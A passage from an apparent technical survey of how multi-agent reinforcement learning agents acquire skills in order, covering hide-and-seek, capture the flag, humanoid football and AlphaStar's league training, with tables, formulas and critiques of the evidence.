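| Ramp defence | About 110 | Hiders lock more ramps during preparation |
| Box surfing | About 380 | Boxes move slightly more after preparation |
| Surf defence | No separate figure | Hiders lock more boxes during preparation |

The distance a ramp moved doesn't alone show whether an agent dragged it towards a fort or away from it. Measuring the preparation phase separately from the rest of the episode helps, because only hiders can move anything during preparation. Box surfing shows up least clearly in these measurements, so working out when it emerged probably depended more on watching the agents play.

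The plots show the average of three random seeds, with a dotted line for each seed, and mark the six phases once for all three. The dates in the table therefore describe the experiment as a whole and do not show whether the timing differed between runs.

To study the effect of scale, Baker and colleagues also measured how much training the agents needed to reach ramp defence. In the standard setup, it took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, over 34 hours. This is about 20% more than the 110 million episodes in their description of the phases, and they don't explain the difference. The agents may have first shown the strategy at around 110 million episodes and fully adopted it later, or the runs may have differed.

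This gap of 22 million episodes is small compared with the 270 million between ramp defence and box surfing, but it is about twice as long as the gap between ramp use and ramp defence. Ramp use must come before ramp defence because the defence is a response to it, but the 10 million episodes between them is only a rough estimate.

### Settings that remove phases

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in simpler versions of the game. Removing the inner walls made the largest difference.

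| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Inner walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

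With walls, the agents reached all six phases even when each team had one member and the boxes never varied. Without walls, teams of one to three reached four phases and single agents reached two. In two of the three single-agent settings without walls, the hider ran away and carried a box as a movable shield. A hider in a corner needs only one or two boxes to enclose itself, but a lone hider in an open space has to surround itself with boxes before the seeker starts moving. If that takes too long, a shield may be the better choice.

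Baker and colleagues think randomness in general helps agents discover tools, and they attribute the missing phases to reduced randomness. The table suggests a narrower explanation, since fixing the number and shape of the boxes eliminated no phases as long as there were walls. Box surfing also took 380 million episodes to appear in the standard game, so agents that reached four phases in a modified setting might have reached more with longer training.

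The amount of data in each update also matters. The standard batch contains 64,000 short pieces of play, each ten time steps long. Halving it made training take more hours but only slightly more episodes. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, Baker and colleagues report that training "never converged". OpenAI said more cautiously in its announcement of the results that these runs did not reach ramp defence in the allotted number of episodes. Small batches may therefore delay the later phases rather than prevent them. A large batch is more likely to include a few of the rare episodes in which a new trick works, and it averages out more of the noise.

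In the standard setup, the value function receives the full state of the game during training, including what the agent cannot see. As a third change, Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent sees. With the same amount of computing, the agents never got past the third phase, ramp use.

The way the training method assigns credit suggests a reason. It compares the value estimates before and after each time step:

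δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, V(sₜ) is the estimated value of the situation, and γ = 0.998 slightly discounts later rewards. The credit for an action is the δ of its own step plus the δs of later steps, each weighted about 5% less than the one before. A δ 50 steps later has only about 7% of its full weight.

When a hider locks a ramp early in the preparation period, the reward is still zero and the benefit is many steps away, so most of the credit has to come from an immediate rise in the value estimate, V. A value function with full information can reflect that the ramp is now out of the seekers' reach, but one limited to the hider's observations may lose the ramp's position as soon as the hider turns around. Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits with progress stopping just before a strategy that depends on preparation. It fits less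 well with the fact that these agents learned to build forts, which also depends on preparation.

Two smaller changes greatly increased the training needed: altering the minimum number of long boxes, and giving each agent its own locks instead of locks that the whole team could open.

### Other rooms and other goals

Baker and colleagues also built a simpler "quadrant" game, in which the inner walls always form one room in a corner, with one or two doors. There are two boxes and one ramp, and agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp. The first four phases appeared again in the same order, although the strategies looked different. Hiders learned to block the doors with boxes, seekers learned to climb over the wall with the ramp, and hiders then learned to pull the ramp into the room before blocking the doors.

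Adding food to the main game also produced four phases. Hiders could eat only while their whole team was hidden, so they ate less as seekers learned to chase. Food consumption rose when hiders first built forts, levelled off when seekers began to use ramps, and rose again when hiders learned to defend against the ramps.

In another version, the food disappeared when a hider ate it and reappeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a quarter as long as those of the play area, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. When the sides were a fifth as long, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after about 45 billion time steps. With sides a sixth as long, they learned this after 15 billion.

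In another game, which involved no hiding, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who gained 3 points for each piece they collected. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion time steps, the hiders instead learned to push the still-immobile seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and then fetched a box.

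This game normally penalized hiders for standing near the outer walls after the preparation period. Without this penalty, they learned to trap the seekers in half the time. When it applied throughout the episode, they took twice as long. Their strategy was much the same in all three cases. The objects and physics were much the same as in hide-and-seek, so the hiders' change from enclosing themselves to enclosing the seekers came mainly from the new reward and timing rules.

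### What the agents could do outside the game

To test whether fort-building agents had learned something general about objects or only a routine that works in one game, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks. They compared the results with those of agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained on a curiosity reward, which is given for reaching situations an agent has rarely visited.

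The hide-and-seek agents learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher than agents that started from scratch at locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They learned slightly more slowly at building a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had already built shelters in millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the rest of the game for the agents to reuse them.

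The fifth task tested counting. An agent watched six boxes move left or right until they disappeared behind walls, and a small classifier then predicted from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents.

Baker and colleagues then repeated the tests with agents from each of the six phases. Agents got steadily better at locking a box and returning, and those from the last phase scored 20% higher than those from the first. Performance on the building tasks was only weakly related to phase, and agents from the first phase, which had not yet used tools, did about as well as later ones.

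By contrast, agents from the running and chasing phase did extremely well at counting, far better than those from any other phase, and later agents lost this ability. This is possibly because players who chase and flee need to keep track of things that pass out of sight, whereas the outcome of most later episodes depends on forts. Curiosity-trained agents that were better at handling objects were also worse at counting, which supports the idea of a trade-off.

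The loss may also be partly an effect of the test, which is a kind of probe because the researchers kept the network fixed and trained only the classifier. The network may still contain the information in a form that is harder to read, as may be the case with the material score that fades from AlphaZero's later layers.

### Do the phases recur?

The closest replication of the full game is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a system for large-scale training. Mei and colleagues used the same game, network and training settings, and obtained the first four phases in the same order, up to five times faster in wall-clock time. The other publicly available systems they tried couldn't handle training at this scale. On a map with twice the area, agents still learned to lock the ramps but took almost twice as long. They treat ramp defence as the end of the sequence, so their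 experiment doesn't test whether box surfing would recur.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the quadrant room with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. It compared ordinary self-play with a method that often starts episodes from situations the agents have met before, favouring those where the agents' value estimates are changing fast or disagree. All four phases appeared with both methods, but ordinary self-play needed twice as much data.

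Chen and colleagues illustrate why the starting point matters with repeated rock-paper-scissors, where a player is rewarded only for winning every round. With ten rounds, random play earns the reward once in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, attempts. If the player can practise the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the practice needed grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Hide-and-seek has the same difficulty, because using a ramp earns a reward only at the end of a chain of correct actions. The method often started hiders inside the room while the agents were learning to build forts, and started seekers near the walls while they were learning to use the ramp.

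This is good evidence that the timing can change while the order stays the same. However, Chen and colleagues date the phases by turning points in the hiders' reward, which falls to about −20, rises to 30, dips to 25 and then reaches 40. They assume the sequence and measure how long each phase lasts, so their method would be a poor way to detect a run that followed a different order.

*AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) provides the best evidence on how often the phases appear, because they trained at least eight seeds in each condition. They widened the quadrant room's play area from 6 to 9 metres, making it 2.25 times as large, and doubled the episode length. Agents discover tools partly by moving an object and happening to benefit, which occurs less often in a larger space.

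In one condition, the boxes and the ramp started in random places. In the others, a second learning agent, the teacher, chose these places and received a reward for finding situations the players could still learn from. The teachers differed in how they recognised such situations.

| How the objects' starting places were chosen | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
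| At random | 60% | 25% |
| By a teacher looking for uncertain actions | 60% | 36% |
| By a teacher looking for disagreement between two value functions | 100% | 89% |
| By a teacher looking for errors in the value function | 100% | 100% |

All conditions reached the first two phases quickly, but only 25% of runs with random starting places reached ramp defence by the end of training. If there were eight such runs, two succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3% to 65%. The rate is therefore very uncertain, but the difference from the two best teachers is large.

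As far as the published measures show, the runs went through the phases in the same order, though some got further than others. In every condition, at least as many runs reached ramp use as reached ramp defence. But Kanitscheider and Edwards detect both phases from how far the ramp moves, so they could miss a run in which hiders dragged the ramp away before any seeker had used it.

When agents discovered a new skill, the value function's estimates shifted rapidly in most situations, while the policy changed mainly at a few key moments, such as when an agent picks up a ramp.

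None of these three studies is fully independent of the original. Ingmar Kanitscheider worked on both OpenAI experiments, and Yi Wu, also one of the original researchers, co-authored the other two studies. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, come from outside this group, but they changed far more of the game. Their agents can fly, there are no ramps, and the rewards and a series of four levels guide the hiders towards blocking doors and windows. Chasing and fort building both appeared. Hiders trained without the levels had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps. That training was too short to reveal much about the original game, and the results with levels show mostly that agents can learn to build forts when the designers guide them towards it.

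In several versions of the game, runs that get far enough go through the first four phases in the same order. The evidence for box surfing and surf defence still comes from the original experiment, and both strategies depend on a quirk of its simulator.

### Competition as a source of new tasks

Baker and colleagues present the phases as an autocurriculum. To test whether agents could learn to use tools simply by exploring, they compared hide-and-seek with training on curiosity rewards alone. Curious agents moved boxes a great deal when the reward was based only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it was based on everything the agents could observe. The curious agents also showed no clear purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Competition evidently directed the agents towards useful objects without a person selecting them.

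An opponent's fort gives seekers a reason to use a ramp, but they must first discover by chance how to use it, which is the hardest step. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) turns ramp use into a task for one seeker and a hider that stays still, and treats even this as a problem that needs a curriculum.

The process also has an upper limit. Baker and colleagues doubt that their game has a seventh phase, because the agents would run out of new strategies. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) says that, in general, the process is limited by the strategies an environment allows and the agents' capacity to learn them. Agents can reach the limit of what they can learn before they run out of strategies, as they did in the runs that stalled with random starting places.

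Recent projects try to extend the process by changing the environment as well as the opponents. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) trains an attacker to generate challenges for a team of defenders, so that the difficulty rises with the team's skill. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a multimodal model reviews video recordings of the agents and recommends the next task. On a set of cooperative StarCraft battles, this method worked better than curricula based on numerical signals of learning, and the recordings were crucial to its success. In such systems, the order in which agents learn skills depends partly on the task-setter's choices, so it is weaker evidence about what they would learn first by themselves.

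*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging these methods by whether agents gain abilities they can recombine, rather than by harder tasks and stronger policies, since self-play can also accumulate tricks that work in only one setting. The six phases are less impressive than they look when judged by recombination, because agents that had played hundreds of millions of episodes were no quicker than beginners at building a shelter around a cylinder.

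## Capture the flag and simulated football: behaviours and internal knowledge over training

Agents that learned to play capture the flag took up one tactic early, used another heavily midway through training before dropping it, and returned to a third near the end. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) tracked these changes over 450,000 games, along with what the agents' networks represented about the game. The study followed one population of 30 agents that copied each other and whose rewards changed during training, so it is hard to tell how much of the order comes from the game itself. A later project on simulated football trained three separate populations. Its designers chose the order of the first skills, but teamwork emerged in the last stage without a prescribed order.

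### How population-based training works

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to tune training settings, such as the learning rate, while a network is still learning. Many agents learn in parallel. Every so often, an agent that is doing worse than the others replaces its network and settings with those of a better one. It then makes small random changes to the settings and continues learning. The settings can therefore change during training without a schedule fixed in advance.

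*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of the method, describes it as continuous learning interrupted by jumps. The jumps matter for the order of acquisition because an agent can gain a skill by copying, without having practised it.

The 2017 paper illustrates the effect with two workers that try to maximise 1.2 − (a² + b²), where a and b both start at 0.9. Training reduces only a in one worker and only b in the other. Alone, each gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.9², or 0.39. In another trial, the weaker worker regularly copies the stronger one's values of a and b and slightly changes its own direction of training. Both workers then reach the best possible score of 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying. The final solution therefore depends partly on the histories of both workers.

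In video games, Jaderberg and colleagues found that copying let the whole population benefit from one agent's lucky exploration. The method is greedy because it copies whatever currently works best. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that this can lower performance later in training. Greedy copying may also affect the order of learning by favouring skills that become useful quickly over those that take longer.

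### The capture-the-flag agents

The agents play a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams of two each have a base with a flag. To score, a player must touch the opponents' flag, carry it home and touch their own team's flag, which must still be there. Players can tag opponents, which makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

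Each agent sees only an 84 by 84 pixel image from its own viewpoint. Fifteen times a second, it chooses one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. The map changes from game to game, so memorising one layout doesn't help. The system usually matches agents with teammates and opponents of similar strength.

Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single result after 4,500 actions gives too little information about which actions helped. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own set of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the opponents capture a flag. The researchers decided which events were good or bad. The reward sizes started out random and then evolved.

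From time to time, the system uses Elo ratings to estimate how often one agent would beat another. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's network, rewards and settings. (The preprint gives the threshold as a win probability below 70%, but evenly matched agents would then copy each other, so it probably means that the stronger agent had to win at least 70% of the time.) Each copied value then has a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. Four increases would double a reward (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

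The agents overtook average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000, according to a rating chart in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). More than half of the training took place after the agents had overtaken strong human players.

### Which facts the network represents first

Jaderberg and colleagues used probes to find out what information about the game the agents' memory held, much as McGrath and colleagues later did in chess. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 facts. For each fact, they trained a probe on the agent's memory state, using 4.5 million game situations. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a situation where the answer was yes above one where the answer was no. Guessing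 scores 50% on this measure, and a perfect probe scores 100%.

Facts about the agent's own base became readable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the early facts about flags as "immediately useful", which suggests that agents first learn what helps them score.

But the agent's own base is also the easiest thing to learn about. The agent starts every game there and returns each time an opponent tags it. On the indoor maps, the walls of each base match its team's colour. A network could therefore learn to recognise its base early even if this knowledge were no more useful than the rest. A teammate is harder to keep track of, since it moves and is often out of sight. A version of the game with plain grey bases would help to separate the effect of usefulness from that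 of visibility.

The point at which a concept appears can also depend on how it is measured. After 45,000 games (10% of training), a probe could detect from the activity of many neurons whether the teammate was holding the flag. At around 200,000 games (44% of training), the activity of a single neuron was enough.

A neuron counted as a detector for a fact if a simple cut-off on its activity showed correctly whether the fact was true more than 97% of the time over 100 games. This standard is easier to meet for rare events. If a teammate held the flag only 10% of the time, for example, a neuron that never responded would already be right 90% of the time. The move from many neurons to one is better evidence of a change in how the network stores the fact than of a change in how well the agent plays.

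### Tactics that appear and disappear

To identify the agents' tactics, Jaderberg and colleagues cut games into two-second pieces and described each moment with 56 yes-or-no features, such as which room the agent was in and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each piece into 128 numbers, and a statistical method sorted the pieces into 32 groups. The researchers then named the groups they recognised, rather than deciding in advance which tactics to count. At every checkpoint, the agents played against the same type of scripted opponent, so the changes in behaviour don't simply reflect stronger opponents during the test.

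The researchers divided the 450,000 games into three phases and plotted three of the 32 behaviours.

| Part of training | Behaviour | Network and memory | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Camping in the opponents' base appears | Many neurons together show whether the teammate has the flag | Picking up the flag has a large weight |
| Middle | Following a teammate becomes very common | One neuron shows this by about 200,000 games | Weights are changing |
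| Late | Following mostly disappears and home defence returns | The agent often recalls the entrances to both bases | Tagging and the opponents' captures have twice their early weight |

Camping means waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. It is a simple way to score again quickly, which may explain why agents find it early. But agents that played the same game without a network component that works on a slower timescale never camped.

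Following a teammate is the clearest example of a skill that agents learn and then abandon. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) explain that agents did this less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. Two players who stay together can protect whichever of them has the flag, but they leave the rest of the map uncovered. Once each player can look after itself, one can attack while the other defends. The late return of home defence fits this explanation, but the two changes could have separate causes.

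Another possible explanation is that agents copy each other. If agents that follow their teammates lose to agents that don't, they will eventually copy the winners, and following would disappear from the population even if no agent had learned to stop. Agents from late in training might still follow a teammate that needed help, which researchers could test by pairing a late agent with a much weaker teammate.

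Home defence became less frequent and then more frequent again, as ladder errors did in Go, so its place in the order depends on whether a researcher counts its first appearance or its return. AlphaZero also dropped a chess opening move soon after adopting it, and hide-and-seek agents became worse at counting.

The agents' mix of behaviours most resembled that of human players after 200,000 games, shortly after the agents had overtaken strong humans. Their play became less like human play as they continued to improve.

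### How changing rewards affect the order

Home defence returned late in training, when the penalty for an opponent capturing a flag was also larger, so it is hard to say whether the agents had become able to defend or had simply been given a stronger reason to.

The rewards could determine whether an agent should attack or defend. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent can expect to pick up two flags a minute by attacking or prevent one capture a minute by defending. If a pick-up earns 1 point and a capture by the opponents loses 1, attacking is worth 2 points a minute and defending is worth 1. Halving the reward for a pick-up and doubling the penalty for a capture makes attacking worth 1 point and defending worth 2, so the agent should now defend, although the game and the agent's abilities haven't changed.

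The order in which facts became readable may have the same problem. Picking up a flag carried a large reward early in training, and probes could also read facts about it early. The reward for tagging rose later, and facts about tagging also became readable later.

But the rewards did not change arbitrarily. Agents with better rewards won more often, so other agents copied those rewards. A large penalty for the opponents' captures may not help much until the opponents are good enough to capture flags regularly. The game could therefore produce the order of learning partly through the schedule of rewards, but another population might find a different schedule that worked just as well.

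Training with fixed rewards would help to answer this. Jaderberg and colleagues trained some agents with the standard *Quake* points, which give 6 for capturing a flag, 1 for picking one up and nothing when the opponents capture one, but their timeline covers only agents with evolving rewards. It would be especially useful to know whether home defence still returned late under the standard points, since these don't directly penalise failing to defend.

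### Why 30 agents count as one run

The 30 agents in the population don't provide 30 independent checks of the order, because they copied each other's networks. The 2019 article includes a family tree of these copies. If 24 of 30 separately trained agents learned to pick up flags before they learned to defend, this would be strong evidence for a common order. But if all 24 descended from one agent that had learned the skills in this order, it would be a single observation.

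Copying can also make learning look faster and more uniform than it is. If one agent in 30 discovers a tactic, about 3% of the population uses it. If the other 29 then copy that agent, the figure rises to 100% without any further discovery. Agents that haven't copied each other still influence one another, because they meet as teammates and opponents. To test whether tactics appear in the same order each time, researchers would have to train several populations with no contact between them.

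### Humanoid football: stages set by the designers

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained three independent populations of 16 players for *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, which later appeared in *Science Robotics*. The players compete two against two in a physics simulator, and each controls 56 joint movements in a human-like body. They receive positions and speeds instead of images. There are no fouls, handball is legal, and the ball bounces back from the edges of the pitch.

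A player that starts with random movements falls over at once and has almost no chance of scoring, so the designers divided the training into three stages:

1. The system learns to imitate 1 hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement. This produces a motor module, a network that turns a general intention into joint movements. Its parameters then stay fixed.
2. Players practise four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target.
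3. Players learn full matches by playing against others in their population. A penalty discourages them from moving too differently from the way they moved in the drills.

The designers decided that these players would learn to move, then to kick, then to play as a team, so that order is not a discovery. Only the order within the third stage shows what the players learned first when left to themselves, and even there they started with skills from the other two stages. For example, the recordings included people getting up from the ground, which probably helps to explain why the players learned to do this so quickly.

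### From chasing the ball to sharing the work

The third stage lasted 80 billion time steps, or about six weeks. Liu and colleagues divide it into two phases, the second starting after about 24 hours.

In the first phase, the players mainly improved their individual skills. After six hours, they recovered from 80% of their falls, and after ten hours they were upright 75% of the time. Their speed and control of the ball also rose rapidly. But teammates got worse at dividing the work between them, because both ran after the ball.

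Liu and colleagues measured this with the formula

division of labour = 1 − (time when both teammates are near the ball) / (time when at least one is near it)

where "near" means within 2 metres. If at least one player is near the ball for 60% of a match and both are near it for 30%, the score is 0.5. The score fell during the first day, then rose to more than 0.85 by the end. At that level, when one player is near the ball, the other is also there less than 15% of the time.

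They also tested what the players responded to by moving one object, such as the ball or a teammate, to a random place and measuring how much the player's action probabilities changed. This test shows whether information affects what a player does, which a probe does not.

| Measure | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of moving the ball, compared with moving the teammate | 40 times as large (5 hours) | Less than 5 times |
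| Effect of moving the ball, compared with moving an opponent | 700 times as large (5 hours) | Less than 10 times |
| Share of passes longer than 10 metres | Below 20% (1 day) | About 40% |
| Kicks towards the teammate's side in a set situation | Below 50% (first phase) | 60% |
| Correlation between the predicted chance of scoring and the ball going to the teammate | Negative (first 10 hours) | 0.2 to 0.4 |

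By every measure, teammates became more important during training, but some of the changes are modest. In the set situation, the teammate is equally likely to stand on the left or the right, so a player who ignored the teammate would kick to the correct side about half the time. The final score of 60% is only 10 points better. Passes of at least 5 metres made up 6% of all touches.

The two phases also overlap. Players made a few short passes from early on, and their control of the ball kept improving for at least a week. The clearest turning point is in the division of labour, which fell at first and then rose. The error bars on these statistics come from 300 matches by the three best players in a single population, so they don't show whether the turning point came at the same time in the other two populations.

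### What the drills and rewards contributed

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment without the drills, again with three populations. In two of them, the players never learned to run and instead rolled along the floor. In the third, they learned to run but controlled the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. With the drills, all three populations reached a similarly high standard. The drills therefore improved play and reduced the influence of chance on which skills the players learned.

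The rewards in the third stage also favoured individual play. Besides goals, players earned rewards for moving quickly towards the ball and for sending it quickly towards the opponents' goal. Unsurprisingly, they learned to chase the ball first. However, only the teammate closest to the ball earned the reward for approaching it. The other gained nothing by following, which may have helped the players learn to spread out later, although no reward was directly for teamwork. As in capture the flag, the weights of the rewards evolved during training.

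When Liu and colleagues added rewards for passing to a teammate and covering more of the pitch, the players did worse overall. They moved and controlled the ball about as well as before, but sent it towards the goal about 30% more slowly. This supports the idea that the pressure to win is enough to produce teamwork once players can move well. However, players rewarded only for goals learned to score but never learned to get up after a fall, even though they had done the drills.

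Other football experiments suggest that teamwork doesn't depend on a human-like body. In the earlier *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and only three controls. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* reports that these simpler players also learned to coordinate by competing. The early period of learning to stand and run is therefore due to the humanoid body.

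Players can learn to cooperate while still chasing the ball. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) describes agents that first learned alone, then one against one, and finally two against two. On average across three random seeds, they passed more as training went on but kept their earlier habit of moving quickly towards the ball.

Opponents can also shape the order in which agents learn skills, as they did in hide-and-seek. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), four-legged robots trained in rounds as attackers and defenders. After three rounds, the attacker had learned to bounce the ball off a wall and into the goal. The defender had learned to move early to intercept the rebound, a skill it has no use for until an attacker uses the wall.

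## StarCraft and the problem of strategies that go in circles

In a non-transitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, self-play can go in circles instead of producing stronger agents. DeepMind expected this problem in the video game StarCraft II, so it trained AlphaStar in a league of agents that kept old strategies in play. The published order in which AlphaStar acquired strategies comes from single training runs of two versions of the program, both first trained on human games.

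### Going in circles

Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each update replaces it with the best reply to its latest version. The first update produces an agent that always plays paper, the second produces one that always plays scissors, and the third produces the original rock player again. Every version beats the one before it in every game, but more training only repeats the cycle.

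Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the previous version also beats all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, this fails after two updates. An agent that moves from rock to paper to scissors now beats paper but loses to rock.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its earlier versions equally often. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of versions then approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in these games is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. The mixture of versions approaches this even though the latest version may still play only one move.

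Richer games can have cycles too. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide 10 coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. A 5–4–1 split beats 4–3–3 by two areas to one, but 6–2–2 beats 5–4–1, and 4–3–3 beats 6–2–2.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play on the game Blotto with three methods that train against mixtures of earlier agents, and self-play's final agent did worst. When they kept every agent self-play had produced, the collection slightly outperformed two of the three other methods, so self-play had evidently found useful strategies and then lost them.

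### Splitting a table of results

To measure how much of a game is cyclic, Balduzzi and colleagues start from a table of results between agents. Each entry can be the probability of winning minus one half:

φ(v, w) = P(v beats w) − ½

A game is transitive if every agent v has a rating f(v) and the result of v against w is the difference between their ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). It is cyclic if every agent's results average zero across all opponents, so wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any table of such results is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

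The split is easy to do by hand. Suppose A, B and C are successive checkpoints of one agent. The invented win rates below are in percentage points relative to 50%, so B's +25 against A means that B wins 75% of their games.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −25 | −5 | −10 |
| B | +25 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| C | +5 | +25 | 0 | +10 |

The row averages are the ratings. B's rating is 10 points above A's, but B leads A by 25, which leaves 15 points unexplained. C's lead over B also leaves 15 points unexplained. C's rating is 20 points above A's, but C leads A by only 5, which leaves 15 points in A's favour. The remainder is therefore a pure cycle in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by 15 points.

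Someone who saw only the games between neighbouring checkpoints would overestimate the progress. Under the Elo formula, two successive 75% win rates imply that C should beat A 90% of the time, but C wins only 55%. A checkpoint can also beat its predecessor more often while making less progress against the one before that. If the ratings stayed the same and the cyclic part grew from 15 to 25 points, each checkpoint would beat its predecessor 85% of the time, but C would lose to A more often than it won.

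The split also depends on which agents are in the table. If the table has only rock and paper, paper looks simply better. If it has all three moves, adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's average result from 0 to 0.25 (counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1), although the game hasn't changed. Ratings within a league can shift in the same way when many agents of one kind are added.

### AlphaStar's human start

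In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with different units. Players can't see most of what the opponent is doing, so they must partly guess which army to build. An army that defeats one opponent may be useless against another.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting agent was better than 84% of ranked human players before it began reinforcement learning.

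They used human games because new strategies are hard to find by chance. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, since it can't yet use them well. It would have to build the aircraft and control them skilfully over thousands of steps before the change improved its results.

The human games also influenced the rest of training. Training penalized AlphaStar when its action probabilities moved away from the imitation agent's, and sometimes rewarded its main agents for following a build order (the sequence of buildings and units a player makes first) from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of human data in shorter experiments with one map and one race.

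| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and build orders | 1,540 |

A program that never acts has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent has 418. The agent trained without human data therefore still played very badly when the experiment ended, and might have needed far more training to learn even basic play. Reinforcement learning raised the imitation-trained agent's rating by only 84 points without the penalty that kept the agent close to human play.

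AlphaStar's history therefore mostly shows which human strategies it came to prefer and how it improved them. Unlike AlphaZero's history in chess, it can't show which strategies an agent would discover first if it learned from scratch.

### The league and its opponents

The final version trained 12 agents for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies of them, called players. By the end, the league had almost 900 players. The agents differed mainly in which opponents they trained against.

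| Agents | Opponents | Return to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents, one per race | The latest main agents and past players | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | The current main agents, or earlier versions if those are too strong | After every saved copy |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | 25% of the time after a saved copy |

Exploiters look for weaknesses in other agents and don't need to play well against everyone. When a main exploiter finds a trick that works against the main agents, the main agents have to learn a defence. The exploiter then starts again from the imitation agent and looks for another trick.

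Main agents played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% were against exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat, or more self-play if there were none. To choose among past players, the system gave opponent B a probability proportional to

(1 − P(A beats B))ᵖ

where A is the learning agent and a larger p puts more weight on difficult opponents. Suppose A beats three old players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, it would meet them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. It would never meet a player that it always beats, so it wastes little time on easy wins, but that player returns as an opponent if A starts losing to it.

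### What plain self-play forgets

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents, using main agents only. They measured strength against a fixed set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they found each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
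| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained by plain self-play typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its older versions. Yet its rating was almost as high as that of an agent trained with the best method, and much higher than that of an agent trained only against past versions. The agent was improving overall while forgetting how to beat some of its older versions, and its rating alone would not have shown the forgetting.

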